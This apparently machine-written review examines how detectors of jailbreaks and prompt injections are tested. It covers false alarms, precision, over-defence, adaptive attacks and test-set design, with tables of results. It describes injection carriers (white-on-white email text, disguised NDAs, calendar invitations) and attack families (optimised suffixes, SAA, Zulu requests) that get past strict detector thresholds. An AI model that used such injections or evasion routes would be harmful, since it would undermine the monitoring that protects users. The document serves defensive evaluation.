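A tester can handle near copies by putting all versions of a text on the same side of the split between training and test data. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) break each prompt into overlapping five-character pieces and group prompts that share about 80% of their pieces. They compare the detector's score with and without this grouping to estimate how much the copies raised it. The method misses translations, encoded text and heavy paraphrases. Goehausen and Sousa also warn that public sets like deepset and BIPIA are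 almost certainly in the training data of the language models that detectors build on, which no later split can undo.

### Limits of held-out tests

A test can be easy even when it uses attack families left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks from such families, with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool, so the detector could have succeeded by learning what that pool looked like and flagging everything else. All four attack families also had the same goal, extracting the system prompt.

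Leave-one-dataset-out testing has a milder version of this weakness when datasets resemble each other. When Fomin held out only AdvBench or only HarmBench, the Llama probe could still learn from the other one, and it caught 71% of the requests in the two sets. When Fomin held out both, the probe caught 45%.

Even a very different dataset is still a research dataset if researchers wrote the attacks or ran the contest that produced them. The 0.912 also depends on a mix of attacks that nobody chose to match the mix of attackers a real system faces. Most of the datasets were limited to 10,000 texts, and about 70% of the attacks come from three of them (BIPIA, LLMail-Inject and mosscap). Fomin acknowledges that the result could overstate or understate performance on a real system, and that it doesn't measure performance against attackers who adapt.

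The gap between the two scores measures how sensitive a trained detector is to a change of data, but a detector with no gap can still perform poorly. For example, Munirathinam's list of phrases is not trained on any data, so holding out a dataset would not change its score, but it caught nearly all the attacks in one dataset and almost none in another.

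## How many false alarms does a detector raise on real traffic?

Detectors often raise more false alarms on real traffic than their developers intended. In one test, a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged more than 20% of those from real users. Many detectors also flag prompts that only ask about security. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that nearly every alarm is false.

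### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% catches 95 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 messages, which makes 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. With an FPR of 0.01%, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms, and about half of all its alarms would be real.

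The share of alarms that are real is called *precision*. It depends on the attack rate, π, as well as on the detector:

precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table applies this formula to the same hypothetical detector, mostly using attack rates from the records described earlier.

| Traffic | Attack rate | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set that is half attacks | 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.99% |
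| Opening messages to the Vicuna demo | 1.75% | 63% | 99% |
| Reusable jailbreaks in a WildChat sample | 0.3% | 22% | 97% |
| Résumés with hidden instructions | 1 in 1,400 | 6% | 87% |
| The example above | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 49% |
| Web pages with injections | 1 in 124,000 | 0.08% | 7% |

Some of these attack rates are minimums, so the true precision could be higher. Still, a detector that looks nearly perfect on a balanced test set could be useless for deciding which web pages a person should review.

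Attacks make up a far larger share of most test sets than of real traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of a hijack in an agent's tool calls. In test sets with both normal and abnormal sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

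Abbasi and colleagues then calculated precision assuming that 2% of sessions were attacks. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught. That precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to classify. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor running on an open Llama model, had a higher AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but its precision would still be only 9.6%.

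*PIDS-Bench* has a similar result for prompt injection. Attacks make up 53% of its main test set, where its best detector had an F1 score of 0.988. If one input in 100 were an attack, that detector's precision would be 43%, and at one in 1,000 it would be 7%.

Precision matters most when people review the alarms. If the system blocks messages automatically, the FPR is the share of harmless messages it blocks. With a 1% FPR, it would block about 10,000 of every million harmless messages, even if nobody attacked it. Both human review and automatic blocking are reasons to report results at very low FPRs, as the PromptShield paper does.

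### Thresholds set on the wrong harmless prompts

To get a particular FPR, developers usually run the detector on *calibration prompts*, a sample of harmless text, and set the threshold at a quantile of the scores:

threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration scores

α is the target false positive rate (FPR). With 200 calibration prompts and an α of 5%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. This works if real traffic gets similar scores to the calibration prompts.

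*Beyond AUROC*, published in November 2026, tests four detectors that read a model's internal activity: MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe. It compares them with a windowed perplexity filter. The researchers ran all five on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna models, using twelve families of jailbreak.

They first set each threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat that real users had sent to the Vicuna demo. The last two columns show the average share of each jailbreak family that the detector caught on Llama 2, first with the Dolly threshold and then with a threshold set on separate ToxicChat prompts.

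| Detector | FPR on real prompts, Llama 2 | FPR range, four models | Caught, Dolly threshold | Caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6–27.2% | 97% | 57% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4–19.8% | 95% | 71% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2–17.4% | 34% | 25% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 7.8–30.4% | 78% | 70% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 2.6–9.8% | 62% | 49% |

On Llama 2, MTK flagged nearly five times as many real prompts as intended. It detected 97% of attacks with those extra false alarms, but only 57% when the researchers brought the false positive rate back to about 5%.

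With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the false positive rate (FPR) up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the small sample isn't the main cause of the high FPRs.

This is partly because MTK and the probe also use Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which makes them less likely to flag other Dolly prompts. But the perplexity filter uses no such examples and still flagged too many real prompts. Real users probably also write messier and more varied text than the people who prepare instruction datasets.

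The Dolly thresholds also gave an FPR above 5% on WildChat in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds set on either ToxicChat or WildChat worked better on the other than the Dolly thresholds did, though not perfectly. An operator without its own logs would therefore do better to calibrate on public chat logs than on curated instructions.

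Two other papers report the same problem. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's hidden states. The researchers limited its FPR to 0.1% on validation data, but the version built on a Gemma model had 6% on test text. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a text-similarity guardrail for agents. The guardrail raised no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models, but with new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

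A detector that raises no false alarms in 192 replies could still have a true FPR of up to about 1.5%, so chance can't explain either increase. By the same reasoning, a tester would need to see no false alarms in about 30,000 harmless messages to be reasonably confident that the FPR was below 0.01%.

### Attacks that a strict threshold misses

*Beyond AUROC* set the thresholds on real prompts, then measured what share of each jailbreak family MTK caught at a 5% false positive rate. The table shows six of the twelve families. NanoGCG is a version of GCG, and SAA puts a suffix inside a fixed template.

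| Jailbreak family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild jailbreaks | 96% | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| NanoGCG suffixes | 43% | 95% | 88% | 92% |
| SAA suffixes | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
| AutoDAN templates | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
| DrAttack | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
| Requests in Zulu | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |

MTK caught most in-the-wild jailbreaks on every model but missed nearly all the SAA suffixes on three of them. A test with only in-the-wild jailbreaks would not have revealed this weakness, just as a test with only GCG suffixes can miss a weakness against human-written prompts. However, the evaluation included only 80 in-the-wild prompts and, for Llama 2, only 42 nanoGCG prompts.

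The SAA result is surprising because MTK's AUROC for that family was 0.94 on Llama 2 and 0.92 on Llama 3. If every attack in a family scores higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC is 0.94. But a threshold with a 5% FPR is higher than 95% of harmless scores, so the detector misses every attack. Something close to this happened on Llama 2, where raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% increased SAA detection from 11% to 100%.

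Other detectors had the same problem. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%.

Results were much worse with the thresholds set for a 1% FPR. This table shows them for Llama 3, again averaged over the twelve families.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Caught at 5% FPR | Caught at 1% FPR | SAA caught at 1% FPR |
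|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74% | 17% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 65% | 20% | 0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68% | 42% | 0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23% | 16% | 100% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 9% | 1% | 0% |

The linear probe's 42% was the best average for any internal detector on any of the four models. The perplexity filter's AUROC is barely better than guessing, but the filter caught every SAA prompt, while the four more elaborate detectors caught none. Adding it to one of them could therefore help, although each extra filter also adds false alarms.

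On the replacement set of SAA prompts, which had 850 different requests, MTK still caught only 0.7% on Llama 3. It caught 97% when the researchers removed the suffixes, so the suffixes were keeping it from recognising the requests. The researchers hadn't re-optimised the suffixes for the new requests, and they counted flagged prompts rather than harmful answers prevented, so some of the missed prompts might not have worked as jailbreaks.

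### What happens when the reference data changes

The researchers also resampled the reference prompts that MTK compares each input with, keeping everything else the same. On Mistral, SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the sample.

The published MTK results seem to come from an unusually favourable random seed. In 50 runs with different seeds, which also changed the attack samples, the published seed had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama 2. The researchers don't speculate about why, but one published run isn't enough to show how MTK usually performs.

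They also tried to fix the SAA weakness by replacing 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks. After each change, they reset the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate. The rates below are averages over three reference sets, so the starting points differ from those in the earlier table.

| Model | SAA caught, before | SAA caught, after | Other families caught, before | Other families caught, after |
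|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4% | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 44% | 32% | 47% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

As a control, the researchers replaced the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones. This didn't improve SAA detection on any model, so the gains came from the new examples. On Llama 2, the control lowered detection of the other attack families about as much as the new examples did, which makes those losses harder to interpret. On Mistral, the new examples lowered it much more than the control did. An operator who adds examples of a new attack should check that the detector still catches the old ones.

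### Harmless prompts that contain attack words

*Over-defence* means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack. It often happens because a classifier has learned to associate a word like "ignore" with attacks, a kind of shortcut described in the previous section. For example, Protect AI's classifier flagged a programmer's question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code.

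In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) created the NotInject test set to measure false alarms. They ranked words by frequency in attack datasets and in harmless ones, then looked for words that ranked much higher in the attack datasets. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, which people checked. A third of the sentences contain one of these trigger words, a third contain two and a third contain three.

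Li and Liu also trained a detector, which they renamed PIGuard in the final version of the paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The table uses the 2024 results, which are more detailed. The other harmless prompts come from two existing benchmarks, PINT and WildGuard.

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99% | 73% | 97% |
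| deepset's classifier | 95% | 66% | 92% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 43% | 14% | 49% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13% | 9% | 79% |
| PIGuard | 13% | 14% | 77% |
| Lakera Guard | 12% | 9% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 28% |

Llama Guard 3 has the best score on NotInject, but it flags very little of anything and also caught the fewest attacks.

PIGuard reduces over-defence with a method that doesn't require a list of trigger words:

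1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flags shows a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens.
4. Add the sentences to the training data and train a new classifier from the beginning.

This lowered the share of NotInject prompts flagged from 36% to 13%, while the share of attacks caught rose from 76% to 77%. But the same model wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences by combining one to three suspicious words, so the improvement may be smaller on text that people wrote. PIGuard also flagged 14% of the other harmless prompts, which would be far too many for most products if ordinary traffic resembled those benchmarks.

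Newer safety classifiers do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. Li and Liu warn that NotInject may underestimate over-defence in specialised fields such as medicine and finance. *CAPTURE* (2025) partly addresses this by putting NotInject's trigger words into prompts for particular applications.

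The form of a text can also trigger over-defence. When Akhi tested deepset's classifier on 418 harmless prompts, it flagged 332 of them, including every document with an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to correct a due date.

### Harmless questions about security

*PIDS-Bench*, published in September 2026, includes 1,472 harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for injections. The researchers took 872 of them from public collections of conversations and instructions, selecting them by topic, such as security or system prompts, and not by whether a detector had flagged them. They wrote the other 600 to be especially difficult. Two people independently judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on 199.

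The benchmark's best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the main test set, but 31% of the public security prompts and 48% of the security prompts written for the benchmark. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem, because about a third of the security prompts across both sets had scores of 0.9 or more. For the three detectors they had trained, the researchers found no threshold that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above and flagged at most 10% of the public security prompts.

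Detectors from other developers had very different results at their default thresholds.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Public prompts flagged | Written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 83% | 77% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 86% | 8% | 41% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 42% | 24% | 10% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 37% | 10% | 22% |

Protect AI's classifier flagged far fewer of the public prompts than the benchmark's own detectors did, so high over-defence on such prompts isn't inevitable. But it also caught fewer attacks and still flagged 41% of the written prompts.

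The researchers then tried a fix similar to PIGuard's. They added 419 difficult harmless prompts to the training data, in the same style as the 600 they had written for the test. The DeBERTa model's FPR on the written prompts fell from 48% to 0.1%, but on the public prompts it only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. A developer who tested only on written prompts would wrongly conclude that the fix had worked. The researchers didn't try adding public prompts to the training data, which seems more promising.

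The DeBERTa model flagged 37% of the public prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of real conversations, but only 5% of those from Dolly. Its training data included rewritten Dolly prompts, which may partly explain the gap, but the gap is another sign that Dolly is a poor substitute for real traffic.

*PIDS-Bench* warns that these figures don't predict the FPR of a deployed system, because most users rarely discuss such topics. An operator can estimate the overall FPR by weighting the rate for each kind of harmless message by how common that kind is. If 2% of harmless messages were like the public security prompts and the rest were like the main test set, the DeBERTa model would flag about 1.8% of all harmless messages, and about a third of those false alarms would come from the 2%. The share of security-related messages could be much higher at a company that sells security software.

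### False alarms in production

Developers rarely publish flag rates from their own products. An exception is *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial, the newest system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Some of the flagged traffic may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate could be even lower.

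The new system runs a lightweight first check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. An earlier two-stage version sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The system doesn't refuse a request because of the first check alone, so a false alarm there uses some extra compute but doesn't block an honest user.

At 0.05%, the system would flag 500 messages in a million. If 100 of the million were attacks, at least 400 of the alarms would be false, though that may be acceptable when the potential harm is so serious. A low rate is easier to achieve for these filters than for a general jailbreak detector because they cover a narrow subject that few users ask about.

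Some users, such as working chemists, could also face a much higher false-alarm rate than the overall 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the predecessor wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets.

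## Should tests include advanced attacks that are rarely seen?

Tests should include advanced attacks, which here means optimised suffixes, injections disguised to fit an agent's task, and adaptive attacks. Testers should report those results separately from the score on common attacks. The score on common attacks helps an operator estimate current losses, and the score on advanced attacks shows how much worse those losses could get if somebody studied the detector.

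The argument for testing mainly against attacks commonly seen in practice is that budgets are limited. A security team that spends a month on optimised suffixes has a month less for the copied overrides and role-play scripts that make up most recorded attacks. Each extra filter also adds false alarms, which honest users have to put up with even if the advanced attack never comes.

The argument for testing against the strongest feasible attacker is that attackers can choose their method after the operator has chosen a detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Their success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, although most had originally reported rates near zero. They argue that a model overfitted to familiar examples can still be partly useful in other fields, but that in security, real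 attacks will always differ from the examples in a fixed test set. They wouldn't call a defence secure if someone could break it by running a cluster of GPUs for a day.

Nasr and colleagues chose to study whether someone can break a defence, not how hard it is, so an operator can't use their result to estimate how many real attackers would make the effort. They accept that detectors are useful in practice, since detectors block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The two sides mostly disagree about how much sophisticated or determined attackers matter, which depends on how many there are now and how many there will be.

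### Are advanced attacks absent or only unseen?

The web searches described earlier could miss disguised attacks because they relied on familiar phrases. Google's scan also missed most social media, where people have already seen injections, because it used Common Crawl, which skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling. Even so, the scan found some promotional prompts more sophisticated than the rest, including an intricate one that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.

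If a researcher knows what share of each kind of attack a search finds, the counts are easy to correct:

estimated number = number found ÷ share that the search finds

Suppose a search finds 95% of plain overrides but only 5% of disguised attacks, and it returns 98 overrides and 2 disguised attacks. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives an estimated total of about 103 overrides (98 ÷ 0.95) and 40 disguised attacks (2 ÷ 0.05). Disguised attacks would make up about 28% of all attacks, although they were 2% of those the search found.

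The answer depends heavily on the search's success with disguised attacks. This table keeps everything else the same.

| Share of disguised attacks found | Estimated number of disguised attacks | Estimated share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 2% |
| 50% | 4 | 4% |
| 20% | 10 | 9% |
| 5% | 40 | 28% |
| 1% | 200 | 66% |

The 28% estimate also depends on luck, because it is based on only two disguised attacks in the 100 results. With one, the estimate would have been 16%, and with four it would have been 44%. Finding none wouldn't prove much either, because a search that finds 5% of disguised attacks would miss all 40 about 13% of the time.

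These percentages are made up, but a researcher could measure the real ones by planting known attacks in a sample of pages and counting how many the search returns. This would cover only the disguises the researcher had thought of. The correction also fails for attacks the search can't find, such as an optimised suffix that contains none of the searched phrases, because it divides by the share of attacks found, which is then zero.

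The résumé study found no optimised attacks, even though it didn't limit its search to particular wording. Such attacks were therefore probably rare in job applications, where most applicants have little technical skill and a plain "Hire Me" is easy to try. That doesn't mean they are also rare in email sent to a bank's AI agent.

### Why attackers might change their methods

Google forecasts more attacks because they are becoming cheaper to run and more rewarding. In the past, indirect injection seemed exotic and difficult, and an AI system that obeyed an injection often couldn't carry out the malicious task reliably. Agents are now more capable, and automation is cheaper. Attacks can also seek money directly, as in the scam Zscaler found, which sought cryptocurrency payments.

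Criminals have also started selling tools for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes adverts on closed criminal forums for programs that put injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. One tool hides instructions in an email as white text on a white background. Another uses an ordinary-looking non-disclosure agreement to hide an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. The calendar tool disguises its instructions as a meeting agenda, and the invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it. Sellers also plan to hide instructions in online adverts, such as in an image's description.

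This is better evidence of criminal interest than a joke on somebody's home page, but it doesn't show that the tools work or that many people buy them. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text in the PDF, because of where it is in the file. Underhill (2026) points out in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that the company had not established that criminals were using these methods widely. Proofpoint sells email security, so it also has a reason to draw attention to them.

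Proofpoint suspects that most criminals haven't changed their methods because deceiving people still works so well. The same reasoning explains why phishers blur logos, and it implies that criminals could change quickly if people became harder to deceive or agents became easier targets.

Rented tools could also speed up the change. In the earlier made-up example, a phisher needed 80 pages to recover the cost of building a tool that earned an extra $250 per page. If somebody else built the tool and rented it out for $150 a month, a single page would cover the fee. One skilled person can make a method affordable for many unskilled ones. But the tools that Proofpoint shows insert short, readable instructions and don't use optimisation. They are new mostly in how the text reaches the agent. A tester who prepares for "more sophisticated attacks" by adding optimised suffixes could miss instructions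 that arrive in calendar invitations.

Reports about general cybercrime show a similar pattern. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used software agents originally designed for security testing. The agents made attacks faster and cheaper, searched exhaustively and learned from their failures. However, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy and easy to detect, though the agency warned that future ones might be stealthier. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency also says that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want.

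These were attacks on ordinary computer systems, with AI as the attacker's tool, so they aren't evidence of how often people attack language models. They do suggest that repeated attempts may become easy before new techniques become common. If a detector had an independent 5% chance of missing each attempt, an agent that made 50 attempts would get past it at least once about 92% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a detector that catches one version of an instruction will probably catch similar ones. But an agent that learns from each failure can do better than one that tries at random. A static test that tries each attack once doesn't measure either effect.

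### Measuring the strongest attacker

It is hard to test against the strongest feasible attacker because nobody knows what that attacker would do. Two position papers from 2025 explain why this problem is worse for language models than for image classifiers. In research on images, the worst case has an exact definition:

worst case = the largest change in the model's output that any allowed change to the input can cause

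The allowed changes might be shifts of at most 8/255 in each pixel's value. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst case, and a mathematical proof can give an upper bound. Researchers who use the same limits can compare their results.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on language models can use any text, since any text might produce a harmful answer. Deciding whether an answer is harmful is also subjective. Automated searches found the worst attacks on image classifiers more reliably than people could, but people still find better attacks on language models than automated searches do. An automated attack may therefore fail because it was weak.

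*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) recommends dividing the problem into smaller parts that researchers can measure. For example, a test could check only whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which software can recognise much more easily than harm in general. A developer could also train a model to hide a key and reveal it only in response to a secret input. Testers would then know that a successful attack exists and could measure how close each method came to finding it. The paper also recommends open models, because companies can change closed ones without telling anyone, as well as public leaderboards and a broad set of well-documented attacks.

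Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the objection that simpler tests could move research further from real attacks. A real attacker has to get past filters, monitoring and request limits as well as the model. People also find weaknesses that narrow tests overlook. For instance, they discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time, which automated attacks had not revealed.

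To handle this conflict, Rando and colleagues sensibly propose that a paper state whether it studies real-world security or tries to advance scientific understanding, and that readers judge it accordingly. A test with a hidden key can be excellent for comparing search methods even if no criminal will ever face one. It is also valuable to show that a plain email makes a popular agent leak files, even if nobody can define "harm" precisely. Problems arise when a developer uses a scientific result to make a claim about real-world security, or the reverse.

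A detector's flags are easier to score than a model's answers, but the tester still has to check that an attack works after the attacker changes it to avoid the detector. Otherwise, harmless text would count as a successful attack because the detector doesn't flag it. This check usually requires a judge, and Rando and colleagues warn that a defence can look perfectly safe because it uses the same judge as the test.

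Schwinn and colleagues also suggest including computing effort in the definition of the attacker, along with knowledge and constraints. A tester could specify an attacker who sees only whether each message was blocked, makes at most 1,000 attempts and spends at most $500. A test with these limits doesn't cover every possible attacker, but other testers can repeat it, and an operator can judge whether such an attacker is plausible. The limits also bring worst-case tests closer to the cost-based threat models that Apruzzese and colleagues proposed.

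The same paper predicted that outsiders would be less likely to break published defences than in image research, where adaptive attacks defeated more than 50. It argued that many researchers lack the computing power or the incentive. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences later that year, but nine of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the concern about resources still seems fair.

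### Expected loss and worst-case loss

An operator can compare detectors by expected loss, which adds up the damage from every kind of attack:

expected loss = sum over all kinds of (number of attacks × share missed × cost per missed attack)

Worst-case loss assumes instead that every attacker uses whichever feasible attack does the most damage:

worst-case loss = number of attacks × the highest value of (share missed × cost per missed attack)

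Two hypothetical detectors have the same false-positive rate. Detector A catches 95% of plain overrides and 10% of disguised attacks. Detector B catches 80% of plain overrides and 60% of disguised attacks. The table shows the loss per 1,000 attacks if every missed attack succeeds and costs $100, using the percentages from the search example above.

| Attacks received | Loss with A | Loss with B |
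|---|---|---|
| 2% disguised, as observed | $6,700 | $20,400 |
| 28% disguised, after the correction | $28,800 | $25,600 |
| All disguised, the worst case | $90,000 | $40,000 |

A is much better if the observed mix is right, but B is slightly better after the correction. The two are equal when about 23% of attacks are disguised, so an operator only needs to judge whether the true share is above or below that. An operator who is confident it is below 10% can choose A, while one who can't rule out 30% has good reason to prefer B.

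Rare attacks can also change which option is cheaper if missing one costs more. Someone who takes the trouble to disguise an attack may have a more harmful goal than getting a summary written in emoji. Even with the observed mix of attacks, B is cheaper if each missed disguised attack costs more than about $1,470, or roughly 15 times as much as a missed override.

Both of these calculations treat the mix of attacks as fixed, but a detector that blocks some kinds more than others can lead attackers to switch. Suppose some attackers whose overrides were blocked each try again with one disguised attack. A blocks more overrides than B, so it would receive more of these second attempts, and it would miss 90% of them. At the original cost of $100, B would be the better choice even with the observed mix if more than about 26% of the blocked attackers tried again.

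Worst-case loss doesn't require predicting this response, but it ignores how likely each attack is. If the same advanced attack gets past two detectors, worst-case loss would rank them equally, even if one stops every common attack and the other stops none. Many detectors would therefore look worthless even while they prevented thousands of small losses.

### When each result should decide

Operators should usually use expected loss to decide whether to test for rare, advanced attacks when the losses are small and recoverable, the attackers are mostly opportunists, and the detector can be updated as attacks change. For example, if a company summarises public web pages and a page occasionally makes the summariser return random numbers, somebody can run it again. The company would do better to catch common attack templates cheaply than to pay for protection against an attacker who has little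 to gain.

The decision to include rare advanced attacks should depend on worst-case loss when one success could do serious or permanent damage. Filters against help with biological weapons are the clearest case, because the average loss can be low even if the one person who gets through could do great harm. The same applies to an agent that can transfer large sums or delete a company's only copy of a file.

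The worst case also deserves more weight when attackers can practise. Anyone can download an open detector and test attacks on it privately, so the operator may see only the finished attack. Attacks also spread by copying, as the DAN prompts did, so one that takes an expert a week to develop can soon become a common template.

Google combines the two kinds of test for its Workspace products, such as Gmail and Docs. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company collects attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public reports. Google then generates variants of these attacks, including some that nobody has yet used in real attacks. It runs simulated attacks on its products with and without each new defence to see what that defence adds to the whole system.

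This is a practical compromise, but it isn't a full worst-case test, because variants of known attacks may resemble each other more than they resemble a new kind of attack. Google keeps the variants it trains on separate from those it uses for validation, but if variants of the same original attack appear in both sets, the score could be too high for the reasons given earlier. Gavish reports that the process increased test data generation by 75% but gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

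An operator whose detector fails a worst-case test can keep using it, since it may still stop most of the attacks that arrive. But the operator shouldn't rely on the detector alone to prevent a serious loss. Underhill recommends using controls that don't depend on the model to limit what an agent can access and to require approval for sensitive actions. If an agent can't send a payment without a person's approval, an injection that gets past every filter still fails unless that person approves the payment.

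## How should a test set reflect real attackers?

A test set should contain recent attacks on the kind of system the detector will protect. Testers should sort these attacks by technique and weight each technique by how often the system receives it. Operators rarely know the exact proportions, but a rough estimate is often enough to choose between two detectors.

### How weights can reverse a result

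Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, have the same false-positive rate but catch different attacks. The table shows their TPRs, along with each technique's share of a research benchmark and of the attacks a company receives. All the numbers are made up.

| Technique | A's TPR | B's TPR | Share of benchmark | Share of real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain override | 0.15 | 0.95 | 10% | 80% |
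| Role-play | 0.10 | 0.75 | 20% | 12% |
| Encoding | 0.60 | 0.50 | 10% | 7% |
| Optimised suffix | 0.98 | 0.30 | 60% | 1% |

Weighting A's TPRs by the benchmark's shares gives its overall TPR:

0.10 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.68

B scores only 0.48 on the benchmark. When attack types are weighted by their share of real attacks, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.89. A company that chose A for its benchmark score would miss 82% of the attacks it received, compared with 11% if it had chosen B.

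The company doesn't need to know the exact share of suffixes to make this choice, because B catches more attacks whether that share is 1% or 10%. If the other three techniques keep their real proportions, A catches about 18% of those attacks and B about 89%. A is 68 points better on suffixes and about 72 points worse on everything else, so it catches more attacks overall only if suffixes make up more than about 51% of them.

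### The procedure

To build a test set, an operator can take these steps in order:

1. Name the system and list every channel through which text reaches the model.
2. Decide what counts as an attack in each channel.
3. Collect recent attacks and harmless traffic from each channel.
4. Find copies of the same template.
5. Split the data by date and source.
6. Sort the attacks by technique.
7. Weight the techniques by frequency and cost.
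8. Set thresholds on real harmless traffic.
9. Run a separate adaptive test.
10. Refresh the set as attacks change.

### Listing the channels

An agent that reads email and browses the web receives text through at least three channels, which are emails, web pages and the user's messages. A test set needs separate attacks and harmless text for each channel.

| Channel | Where to look for attacks | Harmless text to include |
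|---|---|---|
| User messages | Chat logs, jailbreak forums | Ordinary requests, including questions about security |
| Web pages | Pages the agent has visited, web crawls | Pages from the same sites, tutorials about injection |
| Email and calendar | Reported messages, quarantined mail | Newsletters, automated notices, requests from colleagues |
| Uploaded files | Hidden text in real files | Files with conversion errors or instructions to human readers |

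The test should use text in the form the detector will receive. If the system removes code comments before the model reads a page, an instruction in a comment can't do harm, so the test shouldn't penalise a detector for missing it.

### Deciding what counts as an attack

Akhi labels prompts by the intent of an instruction, regardless of its position. A request to correct a due date inside a document is labeled harmless, while a request to reveal the system prompt is labeled malicious whether it appears inside the document or after it. This prevents a detector from scoring well just by checking where an instruction appears. A rule that used only position was right on 54.4% of these prompts.

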